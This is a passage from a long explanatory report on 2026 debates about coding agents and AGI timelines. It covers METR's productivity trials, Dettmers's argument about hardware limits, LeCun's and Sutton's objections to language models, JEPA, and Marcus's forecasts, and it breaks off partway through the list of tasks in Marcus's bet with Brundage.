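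Companies reported more dramatic changes than most individuals did. *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a co-chief executive of Spotify said in February 2026 that its best developers had not written a line of code since December. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code at Anthropic, said he hadn't written any for over two months. The Spotify executive was speaking on an earnings call, and Cherny's company sells Claude Code. The share of code that an agent types is also a poor measure of how much work it saves, since instructing and correcting the agent may take a person as long as typing the code once did.

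### Self-reports and measurements

In July 2025, METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, published the best evidence against trusting such reports. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* describes a randomised trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. Tasks were randomly assigned to allow or prohibit the use of AI. The developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had reduced their time by 20%.

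The average developer thus spent about 119 minutes on a task that would have taken 100 without AI, and believed it had taken 80. One plausible reason is that waiting for a model and reading its output are less tiring than writing code, and people mistake less effort for less time. Programmers who say agents have made them much faster may be making the same mistake.

The trial used tools from early 2025, so it doesn't measure the agents that changed Karpathy's mind. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 and described its problems in February 2026. Developers from the first trial completed tasks in an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more, so both ranges include no effect.

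METR thought the true benefit was probably larger. Some developers had refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and others held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. If a developer's tasks are equally long, and AI halves the time for half of them but makes no difference to the rest, the average saving is 25%. If the developer submits only the tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the measured saving is zero. Agents also make working time harder to define, since a developer can start one on a task and do something else while it runs.

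Self-reports can also understate the benefit. A person who tried a chatbot in early 2025 and gave up may still be describing that version a year later, which is why Karpathy urged people to look again. An expert with an unusual program, such as nanochat, may see less benefit than most programmers would. Some of the benefit is work that nobody would otherwise have done. Karpathy said the main effect for him was that he did more things, rather than the same things faster. In *My personal tipping point*, a developer who blogs as levon003 (2026) describes spending half an hour adding a menu to an internal tool, a job that would not have been worth doing before. This saved no time, because the alternative was to leave the tool as it was.

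The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang measured output instead of time. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports that they found AI increased coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. More activity can mean smaller steps or more corrections. It can also mean that writing code was no longer the slow part of the job, and that reviewing it, agreeing on what to build and finding users still took as long as before.

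These measurements fit a moderate version of what the programmers said. Agents became good enough to change how people write software, but the number of finished products grew much less than the amount of code.

### Dettmers on agents and the limits of hardware

Tim Dettmers uses agents for most of his work and thinks that AGI will not happen. He is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), known for methods that let large models run on less hardware. He published *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025) on 10 December 2025, while other practitioners were changing their minds about agents.

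Dettmers starts from "the physical reality of computation", a phrase in the opening lines that OODA Loop reprints in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can do arithmetic with them. Moving data takes time and energy, and more of both over longer distances, so faster arithmetic alone helps less and less. He thinks designers have already made most of the large improvements possible in graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run AI models, and that GPUs will no longer improve meaningfully. Meanwhile, each further gain in a model's ability takes a larger multiple of computation than the last. Developers could afford this while chips kept getting cheaper. If chips stop getting cheaper, the price of each further gain will rise until nobody will pay it.

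A week later Dan Fu, who works on GPU software at the cloud company Together AI, replied that developers use only a fraction of what existing chips can do. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he expects better coordination of hardware and software to bring the next tenfold gain in performance. Fu could be right about this and Dettmers could still be right about the limit, because a tenfold gain from better software is available only once. If each noticeable improvement in models requires ten times as much computation, that gain would allow one more improvement. Whether that is enough depends on how far current models are from AGI, which neither argument about chips can settle, and on what AGI means, which the two men discussed when they debated their essays in FirstMark's *The End of GPU Scaling?*.

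Readers of Dettmers's post raised a different objection. One pointed out that the human brain runs on about 40 watts, and another that analog chips might be far more efficient than digital ones. The brain shows that general intelligence is physically possible with very little energy. Dettmers's argument therefore works better as a forecast about GPUs and the models that run on them than as a proof that AGI is impossible. That forecast would fail if somebody built a much more efficient kind of chip or found a training method that needed far less computation.

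Five weeks after the AGI post, Dettmers (2026), in *Use Agents or Be Left Behind?*, told readers that agents should write more than 90% of their code and text. This was not a reversal, because he had been using Claude Code for eight months and was already relying on it when he wrote that AGI would not happen. He also wrote that as a professor he no longer writes much code, and that he uses agents mostly for blog posts, grant proposals and reviews of research papers. That may be one reason his figure is so much higher than Heinemeier Hansson's, since an awkward paragraph in a draft does less damage than a flaw in a program that thousands of people depend on.

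Later that month, in *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026), Dettmers described building SERA, Ai2's open coding agents, so he was judging the technology from direct experience.

### Does a more useful agent bring AGI closer?

The table sets out what each of them said about agents and about AGI.

| Date | Person and employer | On agents | Date for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Karpathy, Eureka Labs | Can't do an intern's job; not worth using on nanochat | About a decade away |
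| February 2026 | Karpathy, Eureka Labs | Have basically worked since December | No new date |
| October 2026 | Karpathy, Anthropic | The most advanced do years of expert work in weeks | No new date |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Dettmers, Carnegie Mellon and Ai2 | Should write over 90% of code and text | Will not happen |
| January 2026 | Heinemeier Hansson, 37signals | Produce production-grade work under supervision | None given |
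| January 2026 | Sanfilippo, Redis | Make writing most code by hand unnecessary | None given |
| May 2026 | Fowler, Thoughtworks | Reached a turning point in November 2025 | None given |

Karpathy, Heinemeier Hansson and Sanfilippo all changed their minds about how useful coding agents are, but none of them is known to have given a new date for AGI as a result. The engineers had no earlier date to revise, and Dettmers held his opinions on the usefulness of agents and on AGI at the same time.

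People who think that the first revision should lead to the second usually point to automated research. AI research consists largely of writing code, running experiments and comparing the results. If agents can do this work, a laboratory can try more ideas and build better models, which then make better agents. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in May 2026 that there was at least a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Alberto quotes the passage and connects it with Karpathy's new job. OpenAI had already said in February that GPT-5.3-Codex was "instrumental in creating itself", as Nolan reported, though this is the company's claim about its own product.

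Alberto suggests that small gains would add up if each version of Claude made the next training run 5 or 10% more efficient. Over ten versions, efficiency would rise by a factor of about 1.6 with gains of 5%, or about 2.6 with gains of 10%. That is valuable to a company that spends billions on computation, but it is not an explosion. If Dettmers is right that each step in ability requires a much larger multiple of computation, a factor of 2.6 would add little ability. The argument for a much earlier AGI depends on agents finding large improvements, or on gains that grow from one version to the next. In Karpathy's experiment with nanochat, an agent found about 20 small improvements.

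Research can also be slow for reasons that agents don't affect. If coding takes up a share s of a project and agents make that part k times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k)

If coding is half the work and agents do it ten times faster, the project goes about 1.8 times faster. Even instant coding would only double the speed, because the other half would take as long as before. In an AI laboratory, much of that other half is waiting for experiments to run on a limited number of chips. The gap that Demirer and colleagues found between code and releases looks like the same effect in ordinary software. Clark's forecast assumes that AI will choose experiments and interpret results as well as write code, and success at coding is only indirect evidence of that.

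Success at coding may not carry over to other office work either. According to Nolan, the Fortune journalist Jeremy Kahn argued that such work may be harder to automate because it lacks advantages like programming's automated tests. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI and other global problems, reviewed the evidence of acceleration from 2026 and found it impressive but less decisive than it first appears. He considers the gap between clean and messy tasks one of the biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. He describes attempts to measure it, including a real café and a shop where AI managers have to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Karpathy would reply that people can make almost any work checkable to some extent, for instance by having a panel of models judge a piece of writing. But those models can miss the same problems as the writer, whereas a failed test usually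 points to a real fault.

Karpathy also argued in October 2025 that useful tools need not bring a sudden change, because he regards AI as a continuation of computing. Compilers, which translate a programmer's instructions into machine code, and search engines had already taken over part of programmers' work, and they responded by working at a higher level. Someone with this view can expect agents to keep getting more useful without expecting AGI soon.

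How much better coding agents should change a person's AGI forecast therefore depends on the reasons for that forecast. Karpathy had told Patel that his timeline was longer partly because agents were bad at original code, so their improvement gives him a reason to shorten it. Dettmers bases his forecast on the cost of computation, and an agent that writes his grant proposals doesn't make chips cheaper. He would have a reason to change his forecast if an agent designed a far more efficient chip.

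## Why do Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton still call language models a dead end?

Yann LeCun thinks a system trained mainly on text cannot predict what will happen in the physical world. Richard Sutton thinks a system trained to imitate people does not learn from the consequences of its own actions. Because these objections are about how LLMs work and what they learn from, a better coding agent doesn't necessarily give either man a reason to expect AGI sooner. Both have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and have founded companies to build alternatives to LLMs.

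### Do errors accumulate?

LeCun's best-known argument concerns the way an LLM writes. An LLM is autoregressive, meaning that it picks one token, adds it to the text, and uses the longer text to pick the next. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and that these errors are independent. Then

P(an answer of n tokens is correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

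If each token has a 1% chance of error (e = 0.01), a 100-token answer is correct with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 1,000 tokens, the probability falls to about one in 23,000. LeCun made this argument in a thread on X, which the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces. He wrote that training can reduce e but cannot eliminate the problem, and that a solution would require models that are not autoregressive.

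The algebra is right, but Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that the argument depends on three assumptions: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. The third assumption fails when a model corrects its own mistake. In the counting problem with multiples of 6 and 8, a reasoning model might first write 28, then correct the double counting and reach the right answer, 24, despite the wrong token in its chain of thought.

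Miranda suggests a model with two states, on track and off track. Let e be the chance per token of going off track, as before, and let r be the chance per token of getting back. After many tokens, the probability of being on track settles at

r ÷ (r + e)

The table uses e = 0.01 and invented recovery rates.

| Chance of recovery per token | On track after 100 tokens | On track after 1,000 tokens |
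|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1% | 57% | 50% |
| 10% | 91% | 91% |

With any chance of recovery at all, the probability no longer falls towards zero as the text gets longer.

LeCun could reply that an answer containing a mistake the model can still repair has not left the set of correct answers. Then e would cover only errors the model can't repair, and this objection to the formula would no longer apply. But nobody knows how large e would be under that definition, and it could be so small that the decline hardly matters at any length people need.

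The other two assumptions are also doubtful. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that a few key tokens account for most of the risk of error, while grammar and context make the rest nearly certain. If only 50 tokens in a 1,000-token answer are risky, each with a 1% chance of error, the whole answer is right about 61% of the time.

Errors can also make further errors more likely, which supports LeCun's argument. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes experiments in which models received the plan and all the knowledge needed for a long task and only had to carry it out. They made more mistakes when their earlier mistakes were still in their context. Making the models larger did not fix this, but letting them reason before answering reduced the effect. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy on repetitive tasks fell somewhat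 faster than the simple formula predicts.

LeCun's argument describes a real weakness of LLMs that answer without checking themselves. But it doesn't hold for autoregressive models in general, because models that write one token at a time have since produced correct plans of more than 1,000 steps without tools. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) presents a more formal version of the argument, but has the same problem because it also assumes that later tokens never correct an earlier error.

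LeCun does not appear to have answered the point about recovery directly. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in early 2024, he himself called independence "a very strong assumption". Fridman asked whether a model might drift back towards the truth, since its training data is mostly true. LeCun said no, because developers can train a model on the questions most people ask but never on the enormous number of unusual ones. That explains why e is hard to reduce, but not why a model couldn't correct its own errors.

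In September 2025, a year after o1, LeCun presented the same formula at a New York University seminar. On his slide, he still described the problem as "not fixable (without a major redesign)", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. In a January 2026 New York Times interview, which the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 summarised, he compared the errors to cars in a motorway pile-up. Rayan Krishnan, who runs the model-testing company Vals AI, replied in the same article that models do make mistakes but can try many possibilities before settling on an answer.

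### What text leaves out

Besides his claim about errors, which is probably not his strongest argument, LeCun thinks text contains too little information about the physical world. On the podcast he estimated that an LLM is trained on about 20 terabytes of text, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes a second, the child has received about 1,000 terabytes through its eyes, or 50 times as much data as the LLM.

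That ratio has since fallen to less than two to one. The September 2025 slides gave 110 terabytes for the child and 90 for the LLM. In December 2026, Kiến Thức's *"Bố già AI" bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh* reported about 100 terabytes for the child and 60 for the LLM. Developers now use more text, but most of the change comes from LeCun's estimate of the optic nerve's data rate, which fell from 20 megabytes a second to two.

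The argument can therefore no longer rest on the quantity of data, and bytes were always a poor measure of how much there is to learn. What a child sees is nearly identical from one moment to the next, while people have already compressed a great deal of knowledge into language, as Fridman objected. Children born blind also learn how objects behave, through touch and hearing. LeCun's stronger argument is that people rarely write down what they know about handling things. He gave the example of imagining a water bottle turned on its side, which takes no words.

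LeCun thinks world models matter for planning. In April 2026 he defined a world model as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the next state, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). For example, a person about to cross a road imagines stepping out now or in five seconds, and picks the better outcome. LeCun said that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the results of their actions, and that this might make them dangerous.

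LeCun extended his criticism to reasoning models in a June 2026 interview, covered by the Taiwanese news site 鉅亨網 in *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*. In his view, a chain of thought only helps the model find text that sounds more like a good plan, and doesn't simulate what would happen if someone carried the plan out. His example was the car wash question that had also baffled Karpathy, in which a model recommends walking to a car wash because it is nearby and overlooks that the car has to get there too.

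GPT-6 Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 is evidence against the strongest version of this claim. In a maze game, the model wrote a program to predict the patrols' movements. That program is a world model by LeCun's definition, but it models a tiny world with exact rules, so it doesn't show that an LLM could predict how a wet plate will slide out of someone's hand.

### How JEPA works

LeCun said on the podcast that he and his colleagues at Meta tried for about ten years to teach models about the physical world by training them to predict what comes next in video, as LLMs do with text, and failed. A language model can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary because the list is finite, but nobody knows how to do the same usefully for every possible video frame. If a camera pans across a room, a model may predict a wall and a lamp, but it cannot predict the pattern of the carpet,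 and trying to do so wastes resources.

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It makes its predictions about a summary of the scene, so it can ignore the carpet. Training on images works like this:

1. The developers take an image and make a damaged copy, for example by hiding part of it.
2. A neural network called an encoder turns each version into a representation, a list of numbers that describes it.
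3. A second network, the predictor, tries to work out the representation of the full image from that of the damaged one.
4. Training adjusts the networks to make the prediction error smaller.

If the encoder gives the same numbers for every image, the predictor is always right but the system has learned nothing, a failure researchers call collapse. One remedy is to also train the system to give mismatched pairs a high error, but the number of possible mismatches is enormous. LeCun prefers to add a penalty to the training objective that stops the representations from all becoming alike.

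To plan, the system must also predict the effects of actions. The predictor takes the representation of the present scene and a possible action, and predicts the representation of the next moment. Repeating this gives the expected result of a series of actions. The system compares many series and carries out the one that should end closest to the goal. LeCun would also have it reject any series likely to break a safety rule, though he concedes that engineers could specify the objective badly or that the world model's predictions could be wrong.

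LeCun proposed a similar design for language. The system would improve an abstract representation of its answer step by step, and turn it into words only at the end. He considered this much more efficient than having an LLM write many complete answers and choosing the best.

The published results are promising but small. Meta's V-JEPA, which learned from video, made much larger prediction errors when objects on screen did something physically impossible. According to 鉅亨網, LeWorldModel, a JEPA system from March 2026 with only 15 million parameters, succeeded 96% of the time at Push-T, a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into position. It also planned up to nearly 50 times faster than existing methods. Cadot (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* that LeCun and Randall Balestriero claimed in October 2026 that a small model forms a better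 picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size.

Pushing a block is much simpler than running a household, and LeCun has a stake in the outcome of the October study. Kambhampati, who agrees with him that current technology does not lead to real intelligence, told the New York Times that LeCun's newer methods remained unproven.

### From Meta to AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta in November 2025. Meta had set up a new laboratory to pursue superintelligence after outside researchers criticised its Llama 4 model, and wanted to catch up with its competitors in LLMs. In Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026), he describes his company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), as continuing a project he began at Meta. AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion, and plans to work on industrial control, robotics, wearable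 devices and health care.

LeCun kept his view of LLMs throughout 2026. In April he told the audience at Brown that the industry's bet on LLMs reaching human-level intelligence was "complete BS". In June he was milder, and said that building better language models could be one path but "kind of a slow way". In September, at Sciences Po in Paris, he called LLMs very limited and not a viable path to humanlike intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*. In October he told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction, as Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. On 22 November he attacked the motives of Anthropic's chief executive but made no new claim about what LLMs can do, in a post that NDTV reprints in *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI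 exit*.

LeCun has not shortened his timeline either. He said at Brown that within five years researchers might "at the very best" be convinced they were on a good path to human-level intelligence, without having reached it. That puts human-level AI after 2031 even if everything goes well, which is consistent with his 2024 estimate of ten years for his own research.

LeCun did change his mind about one possible remedy, the neurosymbolic approach. In January 2026, Marcus reported in *Yann LeCun, longtime critic of neurosymbolic approaches, changes teams* that LeCun had joined a second company, whose approach sounded neurosymbolic. Marcus called this a complete reversal because LeCun had long been hostile to symbolic methods, though Marcus had argued for those methods for years and had a stake in being proved right.

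### Which of his predictions failed?

The table compares what LeCun said on the podcast in early 2024 with what has happened since.

| What LeCun said in early 2024 | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| The chance of a nonsensical answer rises exponentially with its length | Reasoning models produce long, correct plans and calculations, though their accuracy still falls on longer problems |
| LLMs "certainly can't plan" | The best ones rival conventional planning software when the rules are complete |
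| Systems that plan their answers will have a design "extremely different" from autoregressive LLMs | o1 and its successors still write one token after another |
| LLMs have no real persistent memory | Software can store notes for them, but their weights don't change as they work |
| LLMs cannot learn to clear a table and fill a dishwasher as a ten-year-old can | No known system learns this as quickly |

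The third row shows his clearest failure. He had argued that an LLM's reasoning was primitive because it spends the same amount of computation on every token, however hard the question. He was right about the computation per token, but six months later OpenAI released o1, which makes up for this limit by writing more tokens.

LeCun narrowed his claim after reasoning models had succeeded. In the interview of June 2026, he said that he used LLMs every day and would leave code, mathematics and paperwork to them, because reasoning in those fields is done in language. He would leave physical action and planning to world models. The Riemann proof that Alpöge and Claude produced in November therefore doesn't contradict what he was saying by then. It is harder to reconcile with what he had said on the podcast, that planning an answer would need a very different kind of system "even if we restrict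 ourselves to language".

He has also changed what he means by intelligence. In May 2026 he argued that LLMs lack it, citing a remark attributed to the psychologist Jean Piaget that intelligence is "what you do when you don't know" (The Decoder, *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*). This definition is close to Chollet's, but Chollet had by then credited reasoning models with some ability of this kind.

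### Who gains from the argument?

LeCun profits if investors believe him. A headline in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026) reads, "He's also selling the alternative." His opponents have at least as much at stake. Demis Hassabis, who thinks AGI is possible within five years, runs Google's AI research, and Anthropic and OpenAI depend on selling LLMs. Nvidia has a financial interest in both sides, since it invested in LeCun's AMI Labs and sells chips to the companies that train LLMs.

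LeCun held his opinion for years at Meta, when agreeing with his employer would have been more convenient, so the money does not explain where it came from. But the money does give him more to lose by retracting it now.

### Sutton's objection

Sutton helped invent reinforcement learning, which developers now use to train reasoning models, but he still thinks LLMs are the wrong place to begin. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*, he argued that an LLM learns what a person would say in a given situation but not what will happen in the world as a result. He said the LLM is copying people, and it is people who have a model of the world.

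Sutton also thinks pretraining gives an LLM no goal. In chess, a good move is one that helps win the game. Nothing comparable makes one continuation of a conversation right, so in his view the model has no truth to check its knowledge against. When Patel answered that the goal is to predict the next token, Sutton said this isn't a real goal, because the predictions don't influence which tokens come.

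The agent Sutton wants would learn continuously from its own actions. It would keep an estimate of how well things are going and use changes in that estimate as feedback. If a chess player takes a piece and estimates that their chance of winning has risen from 50% to 60%, the player can treat that increase as a reward for the move before the game ends. This is temporal difference learning, which Sutton pioneered. The same principle could provide feedback on each step toward a ten-year goal, such as building a company.

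Patel's best objection was that reinforcement learning already gives LLMs a goal, such as solving math problems, and lets them learn from the results of their own attempts. Sutton replied that "the math problems are different", because working out what follows from given assumptions is a kind of computation, whereas an agent has to discover how the physical world behaves.

Sutton's reply doesn't cover coding agents well. Like a programmer, an agent often has to run a large program to find out how it will behave. Sutton has since moved further towards his critics' position. In June 2026 he described discovery as generating variants, testing them and keeping what works, and said that pure generative AI lacks the testing. But he included Claude Code and AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, among systems "capable of true creativity and true discovery", according to The Decoder's *Richard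 Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*. Claude Code runs on an LLM, so Sutton's account implies that an LLM can take part in real discovery once something tests its ideas.

Sutton has two objections left. The first is that language models stop learning after training. A coding agent's weights, for example, don't change when it does a task. Sutton thinks the world is too large for developers to teach a model everything in advance, including what a particular client likes or how a particular office works. People learn such things on the job. Notes and long inputs can partly substitute for this learning, but Sutton would rather have the knowledge go into the weights.

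Current networks are bad at learning from experience, because training them on something new can erase what they learned before. Sutton calls that problem "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Few of his opponents deny the weakness. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, also said in May 2026 that the ability to learn from experience was missing. Sutton's opponents disagree with him about whether developers can add that ability to an LLM.

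The second objection is that human knowledge is a bad foundation. Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argued that general methods that use increasing computation have repeatedly beaten methods that build in what people know. Many developers cite it in support of larger LLMs, but Sutton told Patel that LLMs also depend on huge amounts of human knowledge, and that researchers who start from it tend to get locked into it. His example was AlphaZero, which used no human games and surpassed AlphaGo, an earlier Go program that had learned from them.

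Go is a favourable case for Sutton, however. A computer can play millions of games against itself because the rules are exact and each game takes very little computing. An agent that began without human knowledge in a hospital or an office would make many serious mistakes before it became useful. Sutton cannot easily solve this problem with simulators, since he thinks the real world is far more complex than any simulation.

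Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab in Toronto in July 2026 to build such an agent, so Sutton too now has a company to promote. The agent is meant to have a trillion parameters and learn in real time on 20 watts of power, according to The Indian Express' *Richard Sutton's new venture is a bet against today's AI models*. His recent remarks about LLMs are less dismissive than "dead end", the phrase in Patel's headline. At a conference in July, he called current AI very useful but said it still has no goals of its own, as 金 (2026) reports in *强化学习之父*. In the Sequoia podcast that autumn, he said LLMs represent roughly a quarter of intelligence.

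LeCun and Sutton agree that AI needs a world model but disagree on how it should get one. LeCun wants systems to learn mostly by watching, and recommends using reinforcement learning as little as possible because it needs so many trials. Sutton considers reinforcement learning the basis of intelligence. Reasoning models combine an LLM with reinforcement learning, so their success is some evidence against LeCun's recommendation but only partly supports Sutton's view.

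### What would prove them wrong?

LeCun predicted in June 2026 that by early 2027 the need for a new paradigm would be obvious to everyone, although nobody would have the solution yet. He will have been wrong if, in mid-2027, the leading laboratories are still making large gains with LLMs and most of their researchers see no such need. In July 2026, Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* found little hard evidence that scaling was about to stop working.

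A better test of LeCun's main claim would be whether an autoregressive model could control a robot that clears the table in a house it has never seen, after one or two demonstrations, and copes when a glass tips over. LeCun says current attempts to extend LLMs to robots have basically failed, so success would count heavily against his claim. He could still object that a model trained on large amounts of video is no longer an LLM. For the test to be fair, he would have to say beforehand whether any system that predicts tokens one at a time counts as an LLM, whatever the tokens represent.

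Sutton predicts that agents that learn from experience will overtake those that start from human text. It would be evidence against his view if an LLM learned on the job for months, remembered what it had learned, and outperformed agents built without human data. He could fairly say he was right about continual learning, but he would have been wrong that text was a bad place to start. The evidence against him would be stronger if an LLM with frozen weights, relying only on written notes, did a job for a year as well as an experienced employee. That would show that the learning he considers essential isn't necessary for that kind of work.

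## Which skeptics accepted the results but disputed what follows from them?

Gary Marcus called GPT-6 Astra impressive on the day OpenAI began rolling it out, but denied in the same post that it was AGI. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI may be as transformative as electricity, but expect it to change the economy gradually. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum, also expects slow change. Every year since 2018, he has scored his own predictions, which have specific dates attached.

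### Marcus on o3, time horizons and Astra

Marcus reviewed his forecasts for 2024 shortly after OpenAI announced o3. He judged that all seven of his main ones had been about right, because the field still had nothing much better than GPT-4. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, he added a "possible asterisk" for o3, which OpenAI had not yet released. This caution was reasonable, since the version OpenAI later released was different from the one it had announced. In a February commentary in Fortune (2025), he argued that scaling laws are observations that may stop holding, and that getting better at predicting words is not the same as understanding.

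By May 2026 Marcus was conceding more. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he called Claude Code a real advance and Claude Mythos Preview "awfully good at coding". He was responding to METR's estimate that Mythos could complete tasks of at least 16 hours. He objected that this figure requires success only half the time and covers only software, and that real engineers may oversee projects lasting months. A year earlier, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had criticized the measure itself, arguing that one reasonable set of tasks could put GPT-4's time horizon at 30 seconds and another at 20 minutes.

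A simple model shows how much the 50% standard matters. Suppose a system is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. If h is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, then

P(success on a task of length t) = 0.5^(t ÷ h)

For h = 16 hours, this gives:

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | about 5 hours |
| 95% | about 71 minutes |
| 99% | about 14 minutes |

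Real failures probably cluster at difficult steps, so these figures are rough, but they support Marcus's complaint. His complaint doesn't affect the rate of growth, though, because every figure in the table doubles whenever h doubles. The 99% figure would reach 16 hours after about six doublings, which would take 18 months at the 89-day doubling time METR measured in January 2026.

Marcus's argument therefore also depends on the doubling stopping, which he expects. He compares people who extend such curves to someone who sees a baby double its weight in four months and expects this to continue until college. He made the same criticism of a forecast that Anthropic would have $2 trillion in revenue in 2030. He wrote that energy or chips could run short, and that methods that depend on formal checking may not work on less formal problems. These are plausible reasons for a slowdown, but they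 aren't enough to predict when it will come. He did offer one testable numerical prediction, a "strong intuition" that Mythos would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, which measures the share of online jobs that an AI system can do.

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, accepted on 3 September that Astra appeared to be a genuine advance, though he called the post very tentative. He expected Astra to do best in verifiable domains and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world, and wrote that the key question was how robust its new abilities were. Earlier that year, an article in his newsletter had argued that success on benchmarks does not entail general intelligence, in reply to researchers who had claimed in a scientific journal that passing the Turing test was evidence of AGI (Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly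 exaggerated*).

### His date for AGI

Marcus's latest dated forecast, from December 2025, is that AGI will not arrive in 2026 or 2027 (*Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*). That is a weaker claim than his 2022 bet with Wadhwa, which ruled out AGI by 2029. AGI Friday's *Boom XOR Bust*, a newsletter post from some time after GPT-5's release, reports that he had shifted to saying AGI was "at least a decade away", which would rule it out until about 2035. The newsletter's writer saw this as a softening and was shocked that a prominent skeptic now claimed so little. Marcus's post on Astra gives no date.

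In all these statements, Marcus predicts only that AGI will not arrive by a given date. Someone who expects AGI in 2036 and someone who expects it in 2100 could both have made them, so they can't show whether o3 or Astra changed his expectations.

Marcus counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. Some were easy, such as the prediction that AGI would not arrive that year. One of his predictions for 2026 was that people would remember 2025 as the peak of an AI bubble. This is hard to test, because he added that valuations might rise before they fell and gave no date for the fall.

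### Can an LLM's success prove Marcus right?

In his post on Astra, Marcus claims "extraordinarily vindicating" evidence for neurosymbolic AI, the mix of neural networks and explicit symbols that he has long promoted. He reproduces an ARC Prize post describing how Astra kept track of a game. Astra used a shorthand to record the level, the position of a hub and the lengths of various mechanisms, and noted what each control did. Marcus reads these notes as a symbolic world model.

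Marcus had committed himself to this view in advance. In June 2024 he wrote that LLMs would never become AGI on their own, and in January 2026 he pointed to a blueprint he had published in 2020 for joining neural networks to systems based on logic. His view implies that systems without symbolic parts will stall. Astra would confirm this prediction only if it had such parts and did much worse without them.

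Whether Astra has symbolic parts depends on what counts as one. Engineers can build a logic program into an AI system, which is closest to the 2020 blueprint. They can also let a model run code in an outside program, as coding agents do. Astra's shorthand may be neither, because as far as outsiders can tell, it is text that a neural network produced, like the rest of its output. If that is enough to make a system neurosymbolic, then every chain of thought is too, and no success by a reasoning model could count against Marcus. He complained in the same post that little is known about how Astra works, which is a good reason not to claim vindication yet.

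Two results go against the stronger version of his claim, because neither model needed outside symbolic software. Without tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved slightly more planning problems than the best conventional planner. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that preserved its reasoning, and ARC Prize used a different set-up to test what it could do by writing and running programs.

In May Marcus had also suggested that much of the recent progress came from code interpreters, verification and harnesses rather than larger models. He is probably right that these matter a great deal, since Astra's score depended heavily on its harness. But with ARC Prize's Standard harness, the scores of OpenAI's models still rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September, so something in the model or its training must have improved. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether that was size, more reinforcement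 learning or better note-taking.

Researchers could test how much the shorthand contributes by making Astra keep its notes in ordinary sentences and seeing whether its score falls. They could also change an entry without telling the model, for instance by doubling the recorded length of a mechanism. If the model's next moves fitted the false length, it would be using the notes to choose its actions. For coding, they could put an old model into a new harness and a new model into an old harness, and compare the gains. Such experiments could show that symbols helped Astra, but not that AGI requires a system designed the way Marcus recommends.

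### The bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus made a more demanding commitment on 30 December 2024, when he agreed a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027:

1. Follow a new mainstream film, know when to laugh, and explain its characters and plot without inventing anything.
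2. Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, of New York Times length and quality, without obvious fabrications.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
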